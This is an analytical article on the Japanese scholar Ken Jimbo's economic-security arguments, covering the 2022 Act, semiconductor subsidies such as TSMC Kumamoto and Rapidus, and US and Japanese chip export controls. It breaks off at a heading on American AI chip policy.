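# Ken Jimbo on economic security, semiconductors and US–China technology competition

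## Ken Jimbo and his case for a new economic security policy

Ken Jimbo is a Japanese scholar of international relations who writes on defence, Japan's alliance with the United States and economic security. Economic security means protecting a country's safety and independence by economic means, such as securing supplies and controlling key technology. Rivalry between the United States and China affects Japan because it has close ties to both. China accounted for a fifth of Japan's goods trade in 2023 (Armstrong 2024, *Economic Security in Japan*), while Japan relies on the United States for technology and military protection.

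Jimbo is a professor in the Faculty of Policy Management at Keio University and president of the Asia Pacific Initiative, a think tank. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics' profile *Ken Jimbo*, he was a senior adviser to the National Security Secretariat, the staff of Japan's National Security Council, from 2018 to 2020 and a special adviser to the defence minister in 2020. His posts and research are in security rather than economics, and he treats technology and trade largely as parts of national defence.

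Jimbo stated his views on economic security most directly in two short essays for general readers. *How Japan should approach military tech competition* (2021) deals with dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and gives robotics, artificial intelligence and quantum computing as examples. *How Japan is building on U.S. policy for economic security* (2022) explains more fully why Japan needed a new policy. The Japan Times published it on 14 August 2022, three months after parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act and two months before Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Keio University's list of his books also includes two chapters in Japanese, "The Rise of Geoeconomics and Japan's Course" (2017) and "Japan–US Relations and Economic Security" (2024). His most recent paper on the Japan–US alliance is "Japan and a Discretionary Superpower"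 (March 2026).

### Autonomy and indispensability

The phrase "economic security" has changed its meaning in Japan. According to the foreign-affairs magazine *Gaiko* (2021), it used to refer to a stable national economy and stockpiles of resources, but the emphasis then shifted to struggles for dominance by economic means. The governing Liberal Democratic Party set out the newer meaning in a December 2020 proposal, which defined economic security as "ensuring Japan's independence, survival and prosperity from an economic perspective" (English version in Amano, 2023). This definition is so broad that it excludes very little, and policy relies mostly on two narrower ideas.

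Strategic autonomy means not depending so much on one country that it can apply pressure by cutting off supply. A government pursues it by finding second suppliers, building up stocks or paying for substitutes. Strategic indispensability means holding technologies or products that other countries cannot replace, so that a country that coerces the holder risks harming itself. Keidanren (2022), Japan's main business federation, explains that a country wants both because autonomy reduces the harm from outside pressure, but only the fear of retaliation deters the other side from applying it. For example, a country that buys a metal from five sellers can cope if one cuts it off. If it is also the only maker of a chemical that the hostile seller's factories need, that seller risks losing the chemical if it withholds the metal.

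The second idea, strategic indispensability, is recent. A study group at the PHP research institute, a Japanese think tank, proposed it in a report of April 2020. Yuzo Murayama, a member of the group and a professor at Doshisha University, developed it further that October. Murayama (2020) argued in *日本の技術経済安全保障政策* ("Japan's Technology and Economic Security Policy") that Japan should hold competitive technology in fields that both the United States and China regard as decisive. Both would then have more reason to cooperate with Japan, and Japan would sometimes be able to resist pressure from either. The government wrote "strategic indispensability" into its main economic policy document the same year.

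Murayama used the term to describe the position of a trading country caught between two powers. Jimbo tied it to defence, arguing that Japan should search its industries for materials, components and basic research that could strengthen its armed forces, and develop them much faster. He repeated the recommendation in August 2022, though the English text uses "strategic inevitability", evidently a mistake for the same term.

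Murayama also acknowledged that such a position is hard to use. In the summer of 2019 Japan's industry ministry (METI) tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials bound for South Korea, where Japanese suppliers were very hard to replace. Seoul took the measure as punishment in a dispute over wartime labour, while Tokyo described it as ordinary export control. South Koreans boycotted Japanese goods, and the quarrel put an agreement on sharing military intelligence at risk. Murayama concluded that Japan should first stop such technologies from leaking abroad, and only then consider using them as leverage. In lecture slides from 2023, *地経学時代の経済安全保障* ("Economic Security in the Age of Geoeconomics"), Kazuto Suzuki, who directs the Institute of Geoeconomics, added that an industry without equal in the world may be pushed around for political ends. Despite these objections, the industry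 minister still presented autonomy and indispensability as Japan's twin aims at a forum in December 2025 (METI, 2025).

### Three changes in the world economy

Jimbo's August 2022 diagnosis begins with two kinds of policy Japan already had. The first was export control under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which grew out of Cold War restrictions on the Soviet bloc and later aimed to keep sensitive goods from terrorists and from states building weapons of mass destruction. The second was supply policy, through which Japan, a trading nation poor in resources, had secured oil, gas, metals and food by supporting free trade, diversifying its suppliers, developing its own sources and keeping reserves. Jimbo argues that three changes have made these tools insufficient.

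The first is the rise of state capitalism, above all in China. State-run companies, and private champions under strong state influence, have grown very fast in energy, finance, information technology and telecommunications. Governments have used surplus reserves to set up investment funds, intervened freely in financial markets and directed state firms to make strategic investments abroad. These practices conflict with the trading order that the industrialised democracies built on liberal rules. Jimbo gives no figures and names no firms here, treating the argument as a premise that many of his readers already shared.

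The second change Jimbo identifies is a split in the technologies that new industries depend on. He expects the next generation of industry to join the digital and the physical by combining data on human movement, fast large-scale communication and artificial intelligence. The United States and China compete in computing hardware, mass data processing, IT infrastructure and electronic transactions, and their rivalry extends to the life sciences, full automation and next-generation weapons. A country in Japan's position can no longer count on a single world market for buying basic equipment and selling what it builds with that equipment.

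Jimbo gives most weight to the third change. He writes that more and more governments use their control of sensitive technologies or supply chains to coerce others that depend on them, a practice he calls "weaponized interdependence," borrowing the term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. His examples are China's restrictions on rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and its anti-dumping duties on Australian wine in 2021. He also cites an April 2020 speech in which President Xi Jinping told a Communist Party commission that China must tighten foreign production chains' dependence on it to form "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against anyone who cut off its supplies.

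This leads Jimbo to his central claim that the more one-sided a country's dependence on China, the more likely it is to suffer Chinese coercion. If two countries need each other equally, cutting off trade would hurt both, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. But if one can easily find other customers and the other has no second supplier, the first can make that threat with little risk to itself.

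Of the three pieces of evidence, only the rare earth case involves a supply that the target's factories needed. In the wine case, China withheld purchases, so its leverage came from the size of its market rather than control of a supply chain, although Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also counts pressure through a huge home market as a threat to economic security. In his speech, Xi states a goal but describes no act of coercion. His reasoning is also close to Japan's own idea of indispensability, since both governments want other countries to depend on them and so not dare to cut them off. Jimbo does not discuss this similarity.

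All three examples are also Chinese, though the definition could apply to any country. In the same year, Yongtao Gui of Peking University described American technology restrictions as coercive statecraft that also harms US allies. A 2026 policy paper from RIETI, a research institute under Japan's industry ministry, described the United States as one of two great powers that had weaponised trade against Japan's interests.

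### The rare earth case of 2010

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers need for magnets, hybrid cars, missiles and many other products. In 2010 China supplied more than 90 per cent of the world's output. Vekasi (2018) pointed out in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* that economic pressure should have worked about as well as it ever can, because China had a near-monopoly and there were few substitutes. This makes the rare earths case the best available test of Jimbo's claim.

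Wang, Cook and Teixeira (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. On 7 September the fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the disputed Senkaku Islands, which China calls Diaoyu. On 19 September Japan extended the captain's detention, and two days later Japanese companies began reporting that expected shipments had stopped. Japan released him on 25 September. Chinese customs offices let some cargo through several days later, but delays continued into November.

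Beijing denied throughout that it had imposed a ban, and some scholars have doubted it too. China had announced in July, well before the collision, that it would cut export quotas by 72 per cent for the rest of the year. Armstrong holds that these earlier restrictions cast doubt on whether the stoppage was coercive at all, a doubt already aired in an article of 2013, *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*

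The evidence for a stoppage is stronger. Japan's industry ministry surveyed 152 firms in October 2010 and received 66 replies. Of those firms, 31 traded in rare earths, and all of them had run into obstacles; by Vekasi's account, 35 per cent had seen Chinese customs refuse their export licences. Wang and colleagues add that traders at the time did not expect producers to exhaust their quotas before late October, and that even producers with quota left held back. They also explain that the monthly trade totals on which sceptics rely could miss the disruption, because the totals combine cheap and costly elements and a price rise can hide a fall in tonnage. The stoppage therefore appears to have been real and linked to the dispute, even if Beijing improvised it with tools made for industrial policy.

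Whether it worked depends on what China wanted. If China wanted the captain freed, it got that within days, though it was also applying other pressure, including the detention of four Japanese nationals. It gained nothing on the larger question of who owns the islands, which Japan effectively nationalised in 2012. Vekasi judges the episode a failure for that reason, and because Japan responded by looking for other suppliers. The industry ministry offered about 42 billion yen in subsidies to cut reliance on China, and Japanese companies invested in mines and processing from Kazakhstan to Australia.

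Vekasi also tested whether politics or prices drove that search, using monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014 and a statistical model that separates the September shock from changes in quotas and prices. Quotas and prices did not fully explain Japan's behaviour. Japan also diversified its suppliers more than the United States, which faced the same market without the political pressure. On an index where 0 means a single supplier and values near 1 mean many, both countries scored about 0.2 before the dispute. Japan then rose to about 0.6, while the United States was at about 0.4 in 2013–14.

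Later events support Jimbo's case better than anything in his essay, because the old kind of diversification lasted only while somebody was willing to pay for it. According to Armstrong, Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from over 95 per cent to around 50 per cent by 2012, then climbed back above 70 per cent because Chinese supplies were cheap.

### Does economic coercion work?

In *Deny, Deflect, Deter*, Reynolds and Goodman (2023), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that countries seldom give way to Chinese coercion, although Jimbo's description of them falling "prey" to it suggests that they do. The study examined eight cases since 2010, in which China targeted Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Mongolia, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Lithuania. China did not impose significant costs on the target's economy as a whole in any of them,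 and it rarely achieved its immediate aim. The clearest exception was Mongolia, which apologised for a visit by the Dalai Lama and promised not to allow another.

Jimbo's second example is Australia, which did not give in to the measures China imposed after Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origin of Covid-19. The measures affected goods worth 17 billion Australian dollars, about 12 per cent of the country's exports to China. Australian exporters found other buyers, and the government took its complaints to the World Trade Organization. Armstrong credits open world markets for the result and warns that the same measures would do far more damage if those markets closed.

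Xue Gong, a China specialist at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, has given the most direct reply. In *China's Use of Economic Punishment* (2026), written after Beijing announced new export controls against Japan that January, Gong accepts that targets rarely change course. But she argues that Beijing also wants to influence third countries, which see what a target suffers and grow more careful about Taiwan and other matters that China calls its core interests, and to show the Chinese public that its government is acting. Beijing will accept lost market share and a worse reputation to achieve this. It is also able to continue, since in 2024 China had about 91 per cent of the world's capacity to separate and refine rare earths.

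Gong explains well why China persists, but she does not show that third countries have held back. Reynolds and Goodman think such an effect is likely but concede that it is hard to measure. A list of open disputes will understate it, because the list omits governments that stay silent for fear of losing trade. The safer reading of Jimbo's claim is that one-sided dependence exposes a country to pressure and to real losses in particular industries. There is much less evidence that dependence makes a country obey.

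The disagreement matters for the choice between Japan's two aims. The case for indispensability rests on the idea that a country others cannot do without can retaliate. Reynolds and Goodman, advising Washington, distrust that kind of deterrence. They argue that threats to retaliate in kind would hurt China too little to change its behaviour, that larger threats would not be believable, and that the smaller country would suffer most from any escalation. They would rather make coercion pointless in advance by arranging backup suppliers and quick relief for the industries it hits. On their account, autonomy does deter, but slowly, as the other side learns that pressure fails.

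## The 2022 Act, chip supplies and the protection of technology

The Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022 pursues Japan's two aims, autonomy through rules on supplies and infrastructure, and indispensability through research funding. Jimbo's August 2022 essay names the Act's four pillars but does not explain how they work.

### How the four pillars work

Under the supply pillar, the cabinet designates products that people or industry cannot do without and for which Japan relies too heavily on foreign sources. According to Armstrong, it first designated eleven, including semiconductors, storage batteries, permanent magnets and aircraft parts. A company in one of these fields can send the responsible minister a plan to add production in Japan, find new suppliers or build up stocks. If the minister approves it, the company can receive subsidies or cheap loans. In return, the company must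 report on its purchases and stocks, as the Waseda University economist Yasuyuki Todo (2026) explains in *経済安全保障とサプライチェーンの強靭性* ("Economic Security and Supply Chain Resilience").

Under the infrastructure pillar, designated companies in electricity, railways, aviation, telecommunications, banking, insurance and similar services must notify the government before they install key equipment or hire an outside firm to maintain or manage it. The ministry in charge then checks whether a foreign power could use the supplier to interrupt the service, and it can order changes. For example, a bank replacing its payment system has to disclose who will build and maintain the new one.

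Under the technology pillar, the government pays for research in 20 fields and sets up councils where officials, scientists and companies can share confidential information. Inventors normally have to publish their inventions to get patent protection, but under the patent pillar the government can keep applications secret in 25 fields with possible military uses. The applicant may then neither disclose the invention nor use it without permission, but can claim compensation.

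Parliament revised the Act on 10 June 2026. The supply pillar had covered only goods, but the revision also lets the government support services linked to critical products, such as satellite launches, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan Minister Seeks Public-Private Economic Security Collaboration*. The governing parties and most of the opposition voted in favour, but the Communist Party voted against. Its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), objected that the revision enlists companies and research institutes in government strategy and follows Washington in dividing the world into blocs. The paper also called the bill a violation of privacy in its report on the committee vote the day before.

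### Which law pays for chips

Japan dominated the market for DRAM, a common type of memory chip, in the 1980s, but later lost ground to South Korean makers and to companies that design chips and outsource manufacturing to specialists. In *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, Jun Akabane (2026) traces the industry's current revival to the worldwide chip shortage of 2020. Japan's own process for making logic chips, which do the calculating in a computer, had stalled at the 40-nanometre generation. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and the leading factories now work at 2 nanometres.

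The government started spending on chip factories before the 2022 Act existed. In 2021 it persuaded TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making chips designed by other firms, to build a plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. That December parliament amended a law promoting 5G mobile networks so that the state could subsidise advanced chip factories. The cabinet designated semiconductors under the new Act only in December 2022. *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan* (Shiro Armstrong and Shujiro Urata, 2026) nevertheless presents the chip subsidies as a product of the 2022 Act. Todo more precisely names the 5G law as the source of the money for chip factories.

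TSMC's first award was 476 billion yen, and its total is due to reach 1.2 trillion. Support for other manufacturers, including the memory makers Kioxia and Micron, brings the sum to 2.2 trillion. Rapidus, a new Japanese company that intends to make 2-nanometre chips, had received about 1 trillion yen by 2024, mostly through research commissioned by the state. Another law, from 2025, lets the government buy shares in the company.

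The 2022 Act funds much of what these schemes leave out, namely older types of chip, manufacturing equipment and materials. Its list of critical products also includes cloud services, and Japan uses this category to subsidise compute, the processing capacity that AI systems need. In April 2024 the industry ministry approved up to 72.5 billion yen for AI computing facilities at five companies, with more than two-thirds going to Sakura Internet.

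Japan's chip subsidies of all kinds came to 3.9 trillion yen in the three years to April 2024, or 0.71 per cent of GDP, a larger share than the United States spent, according to Armstrong and Urata. They put planned support up to fiscal 2030 at more than 10 trillion yen.

The two largest projects carry very different risks. TSMC's first Kumamoto plant makes chips of 12 to 28 nanometres, which is a proven technology, and has customers nearby in the car, machinery and electronics industries. Todo reports that 86 companies followed it with investments in Kyushu and that capital spending rose by 80 per cent in 2023. He also cites a rise in integrated-circuit output from 604 billion yen in 2013 to 1.1 trillion, but this is weak evidence of the plant's effect because it opened only in 2024.

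Rapidus has to create an industry that Japan lacks. Eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022, and it sent 150 engineers to work with IBM in the United States. It made trial 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, and as of August 2026 it planned to start mass production by 2027. To succeed, it must close a wide gap with TSMC, obtain the best equipment, recruit scarce specialists and find enough customers to make a profit.

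Akabane doubts that even a successful Rapidus would make Japan safer. Almost no Japanese industry uses 2-nanometre chips, so the main buyers would probably be American, and Japan would become one link in a supply chain running from Dutch equipment makers to US technology companies. This is a good argument if the purpose is autonomy. A supporter of indispensability could answer that the policy seeks American dependence on a Japanese factory. But TSMC already makes such chips, so Rapidus would at first be a second source that customers could replace. Japan's materials makers, with about 56 per cent of the world market in 2022 by Armstrong's figures, have a much better claim to be indispensable.

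### Jimbo's proposals of December 2021

Jimbo's first essay appeared five months before the Act passed and dealt mainly with protecting military technology and developing more of it. Japan has since moved towards most of what he proposed. That is no evidence of his influence, because others were already making similar proposals. The Liberal Democratic Party, for instance, had stressed the importance of security clearances in its December 2020 document.

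Jimbo wanted a permanent organisation to judge how foreign investments affect national security, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies together. Japan had tightened its rules in 2020. Foreign investors in designated industries had to notify the government before buying 1 per cent of a listed company, down from 10 per cent, though many could claim exemptions. The change affected 56 per cent of listed companies.

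Jimbo thought this insufficient, and Armstrong's account of the ministries suggests why. The finance ministry ran the system but could not assess technology from a security standpoint, and other ministries had the knowledge of telecommunications and medicine. An economic division of about 20 people, created in the National Security Secretariat in 2020, was supposed to close such gaps, but it coordinates ministries and is not the standing review body Jimbo had in mind. In October 2025 the parties supporting Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi included a Japanese version of CFIUS in their coalition agreement.

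Screening can also protect companies from competition. Armstrong notes that the government classed Seven & i Holdings, which owns the 7-Eleven convenience stores, as "core" to national security while a Canadian company was trying to buy it. He interprets this as a way to make the takeover harder. A permanent body with technical staff might make such decisions harder to justify, but it could equally make them more frequent.

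Jimbo asked for a security clearance system with background checks covering the defence industry, companies with sensitive technology and operators of key infrastructure, and with access depending on a person's position. In May 2024 parliament passed a law that lets the government classify information as important to economic security and share it with company employees who have passed a check. The law is narrower than Jimbo's proposal in that it covers information the government holds and chooses to share, but not the confidential company information that he wanted to protect.

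Atsushi Sunami (2024), president of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, argues for the law in *先端科学技術をめぐる米中覇権争いと新たな国際秩序の形成* ("US–China Rivalry over Advanced Science and Technology and the Making of a New International Order"). He says that public debate focused too much on the penalties for leaks, and that clearances also help Japanese companies join allies' research on equal terms in fields such as cyber security and space. He accepts that the government still had to decide how much information to classify and how to protect the privacy of the people it checks.

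Many export restrictions now cover civilian technology, so Jimbo wanted the government to ensure that every company and university applied them properly, and to avoid discouraging trade and investment unnecessarily. In May 2022 the industry ministry extended its rules to cover transfers of sensitive technology within Japan to people under strong foreign influence. The following year it added chipmaking equipment to the list of controlled exports.

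Jimbo was right to worry about discouraging trade. Todo cites research by Crosignani and colleagues showing that after Washington restricted sales to certain Chinese companies, American suppliers also sold less to Chinese companies that were not on the list. Small Japanese businesses, by contrast, may not be cautious enough. In a 2023 survey that Armstrong cites, 60 per cent of larger firms said they understood the 2022 Act well, while 75 per cent of small and medium-sized firms neither knew about it nor took an interest.

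Japan already had a fund for basic research with both civilian and military uses. Jimbo wanted further programmes to turn the results into equipment, and he welcomed the defence ministry's request for 325.7 billion yen for research and development in fiscal 2022, an increase of 114.1 billion. The defence budget has grown quickly since then, and the Takaichi government set it at 8.8 trillion yen for fiscal 2026. In November 2025 the government also chose 17 strategic fields for investment, including AI, quantum technology and shipbuilding.

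There is some historical evidence for this proposal. Todo describes a study by Gross and Sampat of American research spending during the Second World War. They found that counties that received especially large sums for a given technology produced 40 to 50 per cent more patents in it by 1970 than other counties. But the spending was on a wartime scale, and the lasting gains came mostly from companies and researchers gathering in the same places afterwards. A modest fund spread over many fields might not have that effect.

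### Japan's 20 fields and the American 14

Jimbo's second essay compares the technologies Japan planned to fund with those the United States wanted to control. He writes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 restricts exports of 14 "emerging and foundational technologies", including biotechnology, AI, microprocessors and quantum sensing. According to press reports at the time, Japan had chosen 20 fields. Jimbo finds that the lists mostly match, and that only advanced energy, energy storage, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials are unique to Japan's. He infers that Tokyo intended to coordinate with Washington while making its own priorities clear.

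His account of the American list needs correcting. The 14 technology categories come from a Commerce Department notice of November 2018, not from the 2018 law. The law required the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies and then control them. In the notice, the department asked the public how it should define emerging technologies and offered the 14 categories as examples. The notice restricted no exports, and the department left foundational technologies for later.

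The overlap is also less even than he suggests. All of the 14 American categories except logistics have a clear counterpart in the list Japan adopted in autumn 2022, but only about 12 of Japan's 20 fields appear in the American notice. Besides energy and the chemical-to-nuclear group, Japan added medicine and public health, communications networks, cyber security, space, the oceans and transport. Jimbo was writing before the government settled the list, which may explain the difference.

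The fields that Jimbo thought distinctively Japanese were also American priorities. Another American document, the White House's October 2020 list of 20 critical and emerging technologies, included energy, public health, communications, space and defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This overlap strengthens his inference that Japan was aligning itself with Washington and weakens the inference that it was setting its own course.

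Even a perfect match would not prove that the two governments coordinated their policies. The Commerce Department was considering which technologies to keep from foreigners, while Japan was deciding which research to fund. Two governments that both consider quantum computing important can still disagree about who may buy a quantum computer. Jimbo evidently saw this, since he went on to ask for regular talks on export controls.

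### The economists' objection

Armstrong and Urata doubt that Japan can afford this policy or choose its targets well. After the war, officials could see which industries had made other countries rich and help Japanese companies catch up. Even then the results were mixed. Beason and Weinstein found that between 1955 and 1990 government support went disproportionately to industries with slow productivity growth. Today Japan is at the technological frontier and has no model to copy. Central government debt exceeds 200 per cent of GDP. If Rapidus fails commercially, ministers may find it easier to keep funding it than to admit the mistake.

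Their deeper objection is that the policy treats prosperity and security as conflicting goals. When companies belong to global supply chains, a country that attempts coercion also harms itself, so a retreat from trade could remove a restraint on both China and the United States. Open markets also offer other suppliers when one fails, and a richer country can better absorb the shock. Armstrong had already compared the new measures to insurance and asked whether the premiums would keep rising.

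Todo shares some of these worries but reaches a different conclusion. A company that finds a second supplier bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its customers and their customers. Companies will therefore diversify too little on their own, which gives the state a reason to help. Todo is mainly concerned with how it helps. Chinese subsidies between 1998 and 2007 raised productivity only in industries where companies still competed. Japan's attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to lure high-technology firms to the regions attracted unproductive ones, but later programmes that linked local firms with one another and with universities did better. He approves of the Kumamoto project because it brought in a foreign leader and built on an existing industry. He also views Rapidus more favourably than Armstrong and Urata do, because of its research partnerships abroad.

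Defenders of intervention justify it by the need to protect the state's survival. For Sunami, the main significance of the 2022 Act is the principle that the government may intervene in any economic activity when national security requires it. He adds that nobody would take Japan seriously as a partner if it lacked technology that other countries want. Keitaro Ohno, a former deputy minister responsible for economic security, makes a milder case. Armstrong and Urata quote him as saying that Japan still promotes free trade but strengthens supply chains selectively where national survival is at stake.

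On 29 June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 under closer scrutiny, as the state newspaper *China Daily* (2026) reported in *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*. Decades of trade between the two countries did not prevent this, which supports the defenders on one point. But trade may have limited the restrictions, since Beijing targeted 40 organisations and left the rest of the economy alone.

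A wider stoppage could cause large losses. In a simulation by Inoue and Todo, a four-week halt to all imports from China reduced Japan's output over that period by about 8 per cent, and a two-month halt reduced it by about 40 per cent, because shortages spread from one company to the next. Such results depend heavily on how easily firms can find substitutes. Germany's economy grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022 despite losing Russian gas, largely because other suppliers made up the shortfall.

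That is an argument for preparing substitutes in advance, which Japan has done unevenly. Armstrong and Urata themselves report that state-backed investment in the Australian miner Lynas now provides about a third of the heavy rare earths Japan needs, and that stocks of some rare earths would last up to three years. Yet according to Todo's figures, China's share of Japan's imported car parts rose from 34 per cent in January 2018 to 44 per cent in August 2025, while its share of America's fell from 18 to 12 per cent. Spare suppliers and stockpiles address the danger directly and cost far less than a new chip industry. The economists' objection applies much more strongly to Rapidus, where the state is risking trillions of yen on a product that few Japanese companies yet use.

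## Export controls on advanced chips and who should decide them

Japan can decide how much to spend on chip factories, but it has less say over which chips and machines its companies may sell. This is because American export law applies to many goods after they leave the United States, and to some made elsewhere. Jimbo wants Tokyo and Washington to coordinate these controls closely, but he objects to Washington drawing up the lists alone.

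### How American rules reach a Japanese company

A trading company in Osaka that wants to resell an American measuring instrument to a chipmaker in Shanghai may need an export licence under Japanese law. It must also check the US Export Administration Regulations, because these cover shipments of American goods from one foreign country to another, known as re-exports.

If the chipmaker is on the Entity List, the company needs a US licence for whatever items the listing specifies. Jimbo explains in his August 2022 essay for the Institute of Geoeconomics that a committee of US departments and agencies decides who is listed, and that the Commerce Department usually refuses the licence. If the chipmaker is instead on the military end user list, which Washington introduced in 2020, the company needs a licence for any item the rule covers, even if the chipmaker will use it only for civilian products.

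An instrument built in Japan can fall under American law too. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi describe two tests in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*. The first is whether controlled American components or software make up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. The second is whether the product is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. A chip with no American parts can meet the second test if its makers used American software to design it.

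Washington has greatly extended the direct product rule. According to Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*, it had eight versions by 2025, most of them written after 2018. In August 2020 the Commerce Department applied it to goods made in any country if they contained American technology and were bound for Huawei's products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more versions and made any American content enough to bring much chipmaking equipment under the rule. It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own equipment controls.

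The Commerce Department's export control bureau has unusual freedom. Steinfeld notes that it can add a company to the Entity List without asking for public comment and hears appeals against its own refusals, and that courts tend to defer to the government on national security. A Japanese exporter can therefore lose a customer overnight because of a decision Japan had no part in.

### Jimbo's proposals

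Jimbo reports in both essays that Japanese industry has criticised the re-export rules. His own objection is narrower. He asks Washington only to negotiate the Entity List and the military end user list with its allies, not to give up control over re-exports.

To make that possible, he wants the Japanese and US governments to exchange information regularly on which emerging technologies need protection and which end users belong on the lists. In December 2021 Jimbo called for regular high-level talks between foreign and trade officials. By August 2022 he had in mind the economic "two-plus-two", a meeting of the two countries' foreign and trade ministers. He also wanted to strengthen supply chain controls through the Quad (Japan, the United States, Australia and India) and the G7, and with South Korea.

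He does not say what should happen when allies disagree. Little changes if Washington listens to them and then decides alone, but the list may stop growing if any ally can block a new name. Kazuto Suzuki describes this veto problem in an interview, Chip Capitols' *Japanese Chip Policy in an "Economic National Security" Era*. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries agree on dual-use controls, requires unanimity and includes Russia, so Suzuki thinks it can no longer decide anything. He would prefer a group of about 10 to 15 countries.

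The choice of countries matters as much as the voting rule. None of the groups Jimbo names includes Taiwan, home of TSMC, or gives the Netherlands its own seat. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. When the United States wanted its allies to control exports of chipmaking equipment, it turned to Japan and the Netherlands.

### October 2022 and Japan's 23 items

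Washington took its largest step two months after Jimbo's second essay, before its allies had agreed to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the original rule to 7 October 2022. The rule restricted advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and the equipment for making advanced chips. For this purpose, advanced chips included logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and DRAM of 18 nanometres or below. The rule also barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make such chips. Steinfeld judges that it amounted to an embargo on technology for developing or making advanced chips in Chinese firms.

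But American companies do not make every machine a chip factory needs. According to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, ASML and Japan's Nikon hold an overwhelming share of the market for one important type, immersion lithography machines. Washington spent months lobbying the Dutch and Japanese governments. On 31 March 2023 Japan announced export controls on 23 more items, and they took effect on 23 July.

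Japan's list has eleven kinds of equipment for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one for heat treatment. It also includes a device for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind. Exporters need an individual licence to ship these items to about 160 countries, including China, while a blanket licence is enough for 42 others. The industry ministry can still approve a sale to China if it sees no risk of military use.

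The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the industry minister, denied that Japan had coordinated the controls with the United States or was targeting any one country. Hayakawa and colleagues, however, describe the controls as made in cooperation with Washington. Suzuki, who advises the ministry, says the United States asked for them, and that Japan had never before restricted goods in this way without a decision by an international regime. The timing makes Suzuki's account more convincing than Nishimura's. Washington supplied the aim and much of the pressure, but Tokyo wrote its own list under its own law.

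CSIS explained in 2023 that the two countries' rules also differed in reach. Japan did not regulate re-exports, so the owner of a Japanese machine lawfully exported to a second country could send it on to China without another Japanese licence. The ministry could ask the exporter to report such a move but could not punish it for failing to. Japanese engineers living abroad were free to work for Chinese chipmakers, while Americans were not. Japan also had no security screening for its companies' investments in foreign chip industries.

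Tokyo has tightened its controls several times since. In early 2025 it announced licence requirements for advanced processors, more lithography equipment and the coolers that quantum computers need. It also added 42 organisations to its own list of suspect foreign end users, bringing the number of Chinese organisations on it to about 110, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*. Jimbo does not mention this list when he complains about the American ones.

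Hamamoto (2026), who runs a Japanese company that advises exporters, counted four rounds of tightening of Japan's export controls between July 2023 and February 2026 and found no further change by early November 2026. The most recent round came in stages and included a requirement to report some technology transfers in advance, according to Thomson Reuters' *Japan updates export control regulations* (2025). None of these rounds gave Japanese law the worldwide reach of the American rules.

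### What the 2023 controls did to trade

Hayakawa and colleagues tested whether Japan's 23-item list reduced trade. Chipmaking equipment made up 5 per cent of all Japanese exports in 2022, and China bought 30 per cent of it.

They used Japan's monthly exports to 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. They compared chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machinery that Japan did not restrict, exports to China with exports to the 42 countries under blanket licences, and the months before the controls with the months after. Combining the three comparisons should remove the effect of anything that changed demand for all machinery in China, or for chipmaking equipment everywhere.

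After the controls took effect, exports of chipmaking equipment to China were, unexpectedly, about 75 per cent higher than the comparison would predict. The model's main coefficient for China was 0.562, which means that exports were *e*^0.562, or about 1.75, times what they would otherwise have been. They had already risen by about 21 per cent between the announcement in March and enforcement in July. Both increases remained when the economists allowed for seasonal patterns and existing trends.

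Japan's trade statistics put all chipmaking equipment under one code, so the economists also looked at Chinese import data, which divide it into ten. Imports from Japan of machines for physical vapour deposition, one way of coating a wafer with a thin film, fell by about two-thirds. Imports of one type of lithography machine rose roughly fivefold. The economists suggest the lithography machines were older models outside the controls, which Chinese factories may have used to make power chips for electric cars.

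The study cannot show whether the controls stopped the sales they were meant to stop. Even the Chinese codes mix controlled and uncontrolled machines, so a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. The data cover only five months of enforcement, and the Japanese government does not publish how many licences it refuses. Part of the 75 per cent also comes from the comparison group, because exports to the blanket-licence countries fell after March 2023, mainly because of Taiwan. The study does establish that the controls did not cause a general collapse in Japan's equipment sales to China, which was one of Japanese industry's fears.

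American controls may have cost Japanese companies more by leading them to close or sell factories in China. Fukao and Deseatnicov, in *US export controls and the restructuring of global value chains*, counted restrictions in 61 official US documents, estimated how far they raised production costs in each Chinese industry, and compared these estimates with closures and sales of Japanese-owned factories up to 2021. Where the estimate was one standard deviation higher, Japanese subsidiaries were up to 2.52 percentage points more likely to leave. The pandemic and stronger Chinese competitors were driving companies out in the same years, so the figure may overstate the effect. But it supports Jimbo's basic complaint that Japanese companies bear costs from rules their government did not help to write.

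### American policy on AI chips

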